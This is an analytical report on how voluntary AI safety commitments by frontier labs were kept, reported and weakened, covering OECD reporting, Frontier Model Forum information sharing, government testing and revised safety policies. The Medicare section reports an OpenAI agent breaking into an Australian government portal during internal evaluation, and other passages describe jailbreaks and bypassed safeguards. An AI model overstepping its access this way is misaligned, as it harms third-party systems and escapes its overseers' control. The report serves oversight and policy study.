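The Forum may have admitted companies that already did these things, which would be a selection effect. An applicant has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for evaluating their risks and support outside safety research. The last two conditions closely resemble indicators in the study. The four founders wrote the conditions, and Amazon and Meta had to meet them to join in May 2024.

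The capability condition probably matters at least as much. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, and Scale AI tests them for other developers. Such companies have less to red-team, and some of the commitments hardly fit their business. The indicators that separate the groups most clearly point the same way:

- All six members, but only one of the other ten companies, had documented internal red-teaming that covered the required risks.
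- All six members, but only one of the others, had included AI systems in an existing scheme for rewarding reports of flaws.
- Five members, and none of the others, had published safety tests for severe risks such as weapons.

A company whose models might help someone build a weapon has more reasons of its own to test for that, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits, than a company that sells office software.

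Forum membership also overlaps almost completely with early signing, since all six members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Those seven averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Inflection, the seventh July signatory, did not join the Forum and scored 37%. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, however, so the low score may reflect the state of the company more than its absence from the Forum. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first signatories' business practices fit the commitments better, which is another version of the selection argument.

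There is some evidence that joining the Forum changed companies' conduct, but it is weaker. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months by the end of 2024 and scored lowest of the six. This is consistent with the Forum's influence taking time to work, but they may equally have been behind the founders before they joined. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, but the first came out in April 2025, too late to affect any of the scores. The Forum's early briefs, beginning with the one on red-teaming in October 2023, could have had an influence, though nothing in the detailed scores connects a company's practice to a brief.

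Selection is the more likely explanation for most of the gap. To show that the Forum made a difference, researchers would need scores for the same companies before and after they joined, but Wang and colleagues scored them only once.

### Later scores

A later ranking separates Forum members from other companies but gives a different result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on society. Two of its researchers had also worked on the White House study. The index measures general openness, and most of its questions concern things no company promised the White House.

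The five Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were all in the middle group of seven companies, which averaged 36. IBM came first with 95, a record for the index, although in the White House study it had scored well below every Forum member and received no points for red-teaming. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did well in the index, as did those that prepared their own reports for it, and IBM fits both descriptions. Wan and colleagues suggest that Forum members want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

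The change in scores over time does not support the case for membership either. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14 and Meta by 29. Amazon and Meta had joined the Forum in the month the 2024 edition appeared. The researchers changed many of the questions between editions, and other companies' scores also fell, so the declines are not evidence that membership did harm. Still, if joining the Forum made companies more open in general, we might expect some sign of it in these scores. The Forum's work concentrates on severe risks, so any effect is more likely to appear in testing and security than in disclosures about training data.

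Forum members also led on the safety frameworks promised at Seoul, which are closer to the Forum's subject. By December 2025 all six members had published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. Five of the members' frameworks contained capability thresholds, both kinds of halting condition and full capability testing, compared with only one of the other six, G42's. But three members had written theirs before Seoul, and Microsoft, though a founder of the Forum, published one only after accepting the governments' deadline. Here too, membership may predict which companies were ready to act better than it explains why they acted.

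### Practices older than the promise

Companies received some of their points in the White House study for things they did before they signed. The researchers searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signing, and went further back in a few cases. Two of Meta's twenty points, for AI work on climate change and for a free course, are based on documents from 2022. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on one from 2019.

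Red-teaming by outsiders is a clearer example. Four companies outside the Forum (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) scored on that indicator, all because they had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public contest held in August 2023, a month before they signed the pledge. The points are a fair record of what the companies had done, but the pledge could not have caused their participation.

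The study therefore cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments, and it was not meant to. Wang and colleagues assessed whether public evidence showed that the companies had kept their promises, and such evidence is compatible with the commitments having had a large effect, a small one or none. Each of the 480 scores comes with a justification, and usually with a source, so other researchers could extend the study by dating the evidence. They could then look for a counterfactual effect in practices that began soon after a company signed, especially if similar companies that never signed did not adopt them.

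Wang and colleagues also judged every company on its flagship model, partly because the September version refers to each company's most advanced one. But the seven July signatories had promised to report only on models beyond the industry frontier. The study gave Microsoft no point for publishing safety tests because the company's report on Phi-4 lacked results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Phi-4 is a small model, and Microsoft probably never promised such results for it.

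### Writing promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that each future commitment state precisely its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. Their own scoring supports this, since two careful readers disagreed on almost a quarter of the judgements. A promise to conduct external red-teaming, for instance, could specify how independent the testers must be and which risks they must cover. The researchers suggest putting such details in an appendix to keep the main text readable. However, companies may refuse to sign a more demanding text, and the White House had reason to want many signatures.

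They also recommend matching commitments to what each company does. Asking a company that trains no models to protect its model weights achieves nothing, and scorers must then give it either an unfair zero or an undeserved point. Palantir received both kinds of score. A different set of White House commitments, made in 2024 to combat sexual images created or shared without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft separate obligations that reflected the platforms they run.

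Their last recommendation is that the public should be able to verify the commitments. For example, a company might publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each one. The Brennan Center had already encountered a lack of such reports when it reviewed the Munich election accord. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for keeping a page that lists its commitments alongside the actions it says fulfil them. Other companies also published accounts of their progress, but the researchers disagreed with some of their claims. Meta, for instance, counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with companies and governments, which the researchers treated as a separate duty.

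A report after six months would make follow-through much easier to check, though it would still be the company's own account unless an outsider audited it. Wang and colleagues hope it would also clarify whether companies had changed their behaviour. For that, a company would need to describe its existing practices on the day it signs, so that readers could compare them with the later report. The White House did not ask for such a description in 2023.

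## What outsiders and rivals get to see: reports, private exchange and government testing

Wang and colleagues could score only what companies chose to publish. Three other arrangements are meant to bring information out of the laboratories. Companies answer a questionnaire for the OECD, which publishes the answers online. Members of the Frontier Model Forum privately tell one another about attacks on their models and about dangerous abilities. Government institutes test some models under voluntary agreements with the developers.

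| Channel | Convener | What goes in | Who sees it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | G7 governments | Written answers about a company's practices | Anyone | The OECD does not verify answers; readers can compare them with other public documents |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | AI companies | Jailbreaks, threats and findings about dangerous abilities | Member firms | Only the firms that receive the information |
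| Government testing | British and American governments | Access to the model | The institute, and the public if it releases its results | The institute's own testers |

Reports, private exchange and government testing all existed by June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government did not learn of it until September.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's October 2023 code of conduct lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including identifying risks, reporting publicly and authenticating content. In March 2024 G7 ministers agreed to monitor how organisations applied the code and asked the OECD to help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

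The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, which ranged from risk testing and security to labelling and public education. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

The OECD asked some pointed questions, such as how an organisation shares information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse with others. It also asked whether the organisation had a programme for detecting insider threats, which can put model weights at risk. Few White House signatories had published anything about how they protected their weights. But many of the OECD's questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", and Bogen and colleagues found that these drew little detail. When asked about privacy, companies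 tended to reply that they had privacy policies.

The OECD set no length limit, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen of the 24 organisations wrote about the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. A customer using the reports to choose between two suppliers would often find that they covered different things.

The OECD publishes every answer in full without reviewing or verifying it first. It also warns that its recognition of a participant does not certify compliance with the code.

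### How OpenAI and Anthropic answered

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed reports on 15 April 2025. OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had worked on GPT-4o before its launch. It had already described this exercise in the model's system card, a public document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The report's security answers were more useful. OpenAI reported that it had a dedicated insider threat team and that an independent auditor reviewed its security at least once a year, but it gave none of the auditor's findings.

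OpenAI replied that it shared information about incidents "when appropriate", through direct contact with customers, partners and researchers, legally required disclosures, and public posts about incidents with a broader impact. It added that it weighed transparency against security and confidentiality. The answer sets no deadline and does not define an incident, so it is hard to think of conduct that would contradict it.

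Anthropic wrote much less. Nearly every answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about them. This saves effort and gives readers the latest account, but Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, so the linked pages may no longer show what it reported in April 2025.

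About a third of the 24 organisations relied heavily on links. Bogen and colleagues suggest that an open questionnaire may lead the companies that face the most scrutiny, and have the resources to answer in the most detail, instead to send readers to documents they wrote for other purposes.

### Who reported and who did not

By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. They come from a mixed group of organisations, including a Korean preparatory school, which has reported twice, and the Paris public transport operator RATP, which has reported once.

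Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both 2025 and 2026. Google was among the first reporters, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and appears to have reported again in 2026. Amazon reported only in 2025. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI have not reported. Chinese developers are not eligible, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD AI Principles.

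Meta is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that has never submitted a report, although it signed the White House, Munich and Seoul voluntary commitments. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework and helped design its questionnaire had submitted a report.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Paris. The new version has a simpler format, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI. The OECD (2026) announced that more than fifty organisations had pledged to report, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Only about twenty had done so by late November. Amazon and Mistral AI had not, while Anthropic had filed a report although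 it was not on the list of organisations that pledged.

The pledgers that are yet to report have not strictly broken their word, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. It did encourage them to submit by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. At least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had also not filed again, although the OECD invites annual updates.

The OECD presented version 2.0 as a way to reach beyond large model developers, especially to small and medium-sized companies. Judging by the names on the list, it has done so. Frontier laboratories wrote only a handful of the 35 new reports, so readers can learn little about those laboratories from the rising total.

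### What the OECD concluded

When the OECD (2025) announced its analysis of the first reports, it claimed that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers the 20 organisations that had reported by September 2025. All its evidence about those steps came from the companies, and the OECD had not verified it, so the reports show only that these organisations say they are taking such steps.

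Bogen and colleagues report that most organisations did not clearly separate practices they had already adopted from those they were planning or piloting. The organisations described red-teaming programmes but seldom gave error rates or other figures that would show whether the programmes worked.

The findings least flattering to the companies are probably the most reliable. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, reports that few companies had adopted technical tools such as watermarks, and that companies engaged less with civil society than with governments and universities.

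Several participants also told the OECD that answering the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication among their technical, legal and executive staff. The effect is modest and self-reported, but those conversations might not have happened without the forum.

Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Their objection is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that hides it. However, Bogen and colleagues observe that a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting if readers cannot tell it apart from its rivals. They recommend that each organisation state which parts of its report an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what result. This would help readers judge the reports without a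 ranking.

### What rivals tell one another

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sorts the information into three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data that an attacker has planted in a training set.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Firms may share the identity of a suspected attacker, for example.
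- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act on its own.

Suppose one firm finds that users can get its model to explain a step in making a toxin by disguising the request as a translation exercise. It sends the prompts to the other members, which test them on their own models and train their filters to catch any that work. The members have good reason to keep the prompts secret, because publishing them would give them to attackers. They also have reason to make a formal agreement, because competition regulators are suspicious of rivals that exchange information in private.

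In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said the exchange had supported the firms' efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

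The Forum did not say how many items were exchanged, name the firms that contributed or describe any safeguard that changed as a result, so nobody outside the member firms can confirm the exchange's effect. The need to hide jailbreaks from attackers does not fully justify this secrecy. The Forum could publish how many jailbreaks its members shared in a year, and how many worked on more than one company's models, without revealing the jailbreaks themselves. Those figures would at least show how active the exchange was.

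Outsiders could also check whether the exchange works. If it does, a jailbreak that one member has blocked should soon stop working on other members' models, and sooner than on those of companies outside the Forum. Researchers could test this with publicly known jailbreaks, but the results would be hard to interpret because every company can read about those without the Forum.

The agreement already counts in companies' favour elsewhere. Anthropic cited the agreement in its OECD report as an example of how it shares information about incidents, and companies earned points in the White House study for belonging to the Forum.

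The Forum's founding mandate was to share information among companies, governments and other interested parties. In February 2026 it was planning a trial with frontier companies outside its membership, and intended to set up further channels, including some with governments, "as needed". In May it presented at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. The Forum's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety information from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority. They state that the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

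The slides also advise against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This is reasonable, since a company might tell its rivals less if every message could create a legal obligation, but it leaves public authorities dependent on some other channel for information.

### Governments as testers

Of the three arrangements, only government testing lets somebody other than a developer handle the model. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give the United Kingdom early or priority access to their models. At Bletchley Park that November, several governments and leading companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. They did not settle how long before release a government would get a model, or what kind of access it would have.

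Government testers gained access slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had still not let the British institute test a model before release. Anthropic let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model that June. OpenAI told the OECD that it had made voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes in August 2024, and Anthropic signed one with the American institute that month.

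The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. They examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers also tried to bypass Claude's built-in safeguards and succeeded in most cases. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. They reported what the models could do but not what the companies changed in response, and they had no power to delay either release.

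Better evidence of change came in September 2025. OpenAI reported that American government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for users. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a general method of evading its safeguards, which led it to restructure them instead of patching that one weakness.

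Both accounts come from the companies, but each connects a specific finding to a specific fix. The companies had missed these flaws, so the testing probably led to fixes they would not otherwise have made. The evidence of an effect is clearer here than for the OECD's questionnaire or the Forum's agreement. Some of the testing was on systems already in use, so it is better evidence for giving testers continuing access than for requiring models to pass tests before release.

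Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later said that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Those commitments do not oblige a company to let outsiders test its models, so they are too loose to settle whether Google broke them. A promise to give an institute each major model a fixed number of weeks before release would have been easy to check.

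### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and evaluation. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health scheme. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

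Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what happened after the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
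| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. The company explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, had read parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information. OpenAI offered to brief the agency.

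The delay mattered even though the agent seems to have done little damage. The flaw was still there when Services Australia's staff checked in September, so for almost three months anyone else who found it could have used it.

None of the three channels would have warned Australia sooner. The OECD's questionnaire is annual, and OpenAI's second report appeared on 2 October, after the breach was public. OpenAI's conduct was also compatible with its first report, which listed "coordinated disclosure practices for vulnerabilities" among its ways of sharing information. This means that it tells the owner of a system about a flaw so that the owner can fix it, which is roughly what it did in September. But this procedure suits a researcher who notices a weakness in somebody else's website, and in this case OpenAI's own agent had exploited the weakness.

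The Forum's agreement might have covered the incident, since its capabilities of concern include offensive hacking and model autonomy. OpenAI could have told the other five members in August, but there is no public evidence of whether it did. If it did, they could have searched their own records for similar behaviour. That would have been valuable because Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that year that models had reached beyond their test environments. Services Australia is not a member, so it would still not have been told.

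Testing before release would not have caught the agent either, since OpenAI was using it internally. Government institutes usually get access to a model when a company is preparing to release it, and by then its agents may have been running on the open internet for months. OpenAI's agreements were with the American and British institutes, and Australia's own institute found out nine days after OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

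OpenAI disclosed other incidents without any forum asking it to. On 16 September, six days after its email to Australia, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models over the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These disclosures are more specific than anything in its first OECD report, but OpenAI decides which incidents to publish and when. The Medicare breach became public only when the Australian government announced it, about a week after the first six reports.

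OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it accepted that it should have handled its response better and offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

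A duty to notify the victim within a few days of discovering an incident would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. The Forum warns in its slides against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, but a company can send a short first notice and its analysis later. An agreed contact in each government would have saved some of the nine days that the news took to travel within Australia. Any convener could easily draw up a list of these contacts. The standards authority that the laboratories are planning may also write its own incident rules.

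The longest delay came before any of this, when OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline would not have shortened that search, because a company cannot report a breach it has not found. Monitoring agents while they run might have shortened it, and the White House accord of September 2026 calls for such monitoring during both training and deployment.

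## When a promise becomes costly

A company can sign a text, publish a policy or fill in a questionnaire without giving up much. A promise is harder to keep when it might hold back a model or let a rival get ahead. In 2025 Google and xAI were late with safety documents that outsiders expected of them. OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote policies that could have stopped them from releasing or training a model.

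### Google's missing model card

Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and announced that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but it did not publish a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. In April, Fortune (2025) compared this with Google's earlier promises. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed to the White House commitments and to Google's pledge to comply with the G7's code of conduct. Fortune added the Seoul commitments, in which Google had promised to be open, with some exceptions, about how it carried out those commitments.

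Google published a card three weeks after the preview appeared. It was only six pages long, and one expert called it "meager". In August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told Fortune that any suggestion of the company reneging on its commitments was "inaccurate", Nolan reported.

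The White House text is easier to apply. Google had promised to report on major new models, and its benchmark claims suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro was one. But the text set no deadline, so a model card published three weeks after release arguably kept the promise. The lawmakers asked Google for a specific timeline for future reports, which would have closed this gap. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if companies like Google "treat these commitments as optional".

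Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that testers including the British institute had checked the model. But the institute had received the model only after its release. If the model card needed three more weeks of work, publishing it on time would have meant delaying a model that Google believed was ahead of its rivals. Google launched the model without waiting for the safety information, which it published later.

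### xAI's late framework

xAI's delay is harder to explain by competition, because writing a policy costs a frontier laboratory very little. The company had signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Critics complained that the draft lacked specific measures for reducing risk and covered only models that xAI was not yet developing, according to TipRanks' *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism*.

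xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed the date, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had never joined the White House commitments but had promised at Seoul to disclose what its models could do and how people should not use them.

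xAI (2025) dated the final framework 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline and more than a month after Grok 4's release. It described the thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize". AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce risk very little. In particular, xAI's test of how often a model lies had almost nothing to do with the danger of a model causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers did not intend. xAI had not replied to the criticism.

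In March, METR (2025) counted xAI's draft framework among the twelve that had been published. A scorecard of the Seoul promise would therefore show that xAI met the deadline, even though it then released a major model before finishing the framework. A finished framework might have required tests before that release, and those tests could have taken xAI longer than writing the framework.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

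On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework with a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to do four things first:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements;
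- conclude that the change would add little to the total danger of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) quoted critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new version of the framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

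The third condition is less demanding than it looks. Suppose a rival releases a model without filters, and the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack rises from 1% to 3%. If OpenAI then loosened its own filters, the chance might rise only to 3.1%, because an attacker could already use the rival's model. OpenAI could truthfully report that it had hardly added to the risk. If other companies reasoned the same way and loosened their filters too, the chance would stay at about 3% even if the first rival later restored its own. The fourth condition would keep OpenAI more careful than the least careful company, but perhaps only slightly.

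METR had proposed a clause of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic's first policy included one. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. As GovAI points out, Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024 to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's conditions do not require it to seek regulation.

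### Anthropic drops its general promise to pause

Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the work that Anthropic's policy had already required to block biological weapons requests. Staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, deal with complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, and decide which customers to exempt. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy, although he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. This is useful evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, but it comes from an Anthropic employee and concerns the company's own policy, not a forum's.

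The next level of safeguards would have been far more demanding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required security good enough to stop a state from stealing the weights of any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing thresholds at this level within two years. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting its products so severely that the effect would be similar.

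Version 3.0 removed that prospect. The table compares it with version 2.2.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | To carry out the company's own safety plans, whatever rivals do |
| Delay or pause | If required safeguards are missing and interim measures are inadequate | If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safety measures |
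| Security against theft by states | Required above the highest AI research threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against biological weapons | Required | Maintained or improved |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each release | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| Safety goals | Set by capability thresholds | A public roadmap of goals that are not hard commitments |

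Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were racing ahead.

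Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade companies and governments to act together, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

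Karnofsky also thought that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is a serious argument against having a company judge its own models when an honest answer could oblige it to slow down. It is an equally good argument for having outsiders make that judgement, which would have kept the commitment to pause in place.

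Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which will probably be rare. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop an equally capable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a convincing case for safety. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is good enough. A close race with one careless rival meets neither condition, though a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation.

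The Seoul promise to halt has no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic's framework was one of the six with conditions for halting both development and deployment, and those conditions now depend on what its competitors do. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, but Anthropic also changed what it must do after crossing one, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. OpenAI's clause raises the same difficulty.

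### What a pact between companies could fix

Anthropic's official explanation and Karnofsky's differ on whether the present race is a collective action problem, in which everyone would prefer that all companies slow down but nobody wants to do it alone. A reliable agreement would solve such a problem, and proposals for mutual limits among laboratories are based on this idea. Karnofsky does not think the race fits this description, because he believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

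Anthropic's official account implies that an industry-convened forum could in principle restore the promise to pause by getting every leading developer to make it at once. In Karnofsky's view, the companies most needed in such an agreement would not keep it, and only a government could hold them to it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, has offered no such pact. Its entry conditions require internal reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and none of the changes described here would obviously breach those conditions.

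### New presidents, new hosts

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The companies' 2023 White House commitments were separate from the order and remained in place. In May 2025, Anthropic still wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helped to satisfy them. The introduction to version 3.0 refers to a California law but not to the White House or Seoul commitments. Anthropic had not necessarily abandoned either set of commitments, but it no longer presented them as a reason for the policy.

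Three weeks after Trump rescinded the order, about sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. These objections were so different that the changes of government in both countries since the Seoul summit do not alone explain the refusals.

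The refusals had little immediate effect on the laboratories. The Paris statement did not bind any company, and the deadline for the Seoul frameworks still applied. Five more Seoul signatories had published their frameworks by the end of the summit, though xAI's was only a draft.

A summit's host also influences its subject, even without an election. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that the New Delhi summit of February 2026 moved decisively from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), begins with the principle "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". More than ninety countries and international organisations endorsed it, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The declaration's seven themes are voluntary.

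| Summit | Host | Main subject | What companies were asked to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | United Kingdom | Severe risks from frontier AI | Publish safety policies; let governments test models |
| Seoul, 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Safety, with innovation and inclusion | Publish frameworks; halt if safeguards fail |
| Paris, 2025 | France | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Meet the Seoul deadline |
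| New Delhi, 2026 | India | Spreading AI's benefits | Share data on AI use; test models in more languages and contexts |

On 19 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which companies made two promises. They will share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, according to LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The aim is to inform policy on subjects such as jobs. The companies will also evaluate their models in more languages and contexts, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

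In remarks published in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, Vaishnaw named Indian signatories, including Sarvam and Soket, but referred to the others only as "leading frontier AI companies". That description does not show which large laboratories signed.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these "safety commitments". Testing in more languages could improve safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. Both promises are useful and probably inexpensive to keep. But as Vaishnaw described them, neither would require a company to hold back a dangerous model, so they add nothing to the Seoul promise about halting.

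Competition and politics therefore weaken norms in different ways. Under competition, companies tend to keep most of a promise and drop the part that would slow them down. Google published its model card, but only after the launch, and Anthropic kept its classifiers but dropped its general promise to pause. When a government changes or a summit moves, the old text usually stays in force, but the new convener is less interested in checking whether companies have complied. In 2025, journalists, campaigners and individual lawmakers did much of that checking instead.

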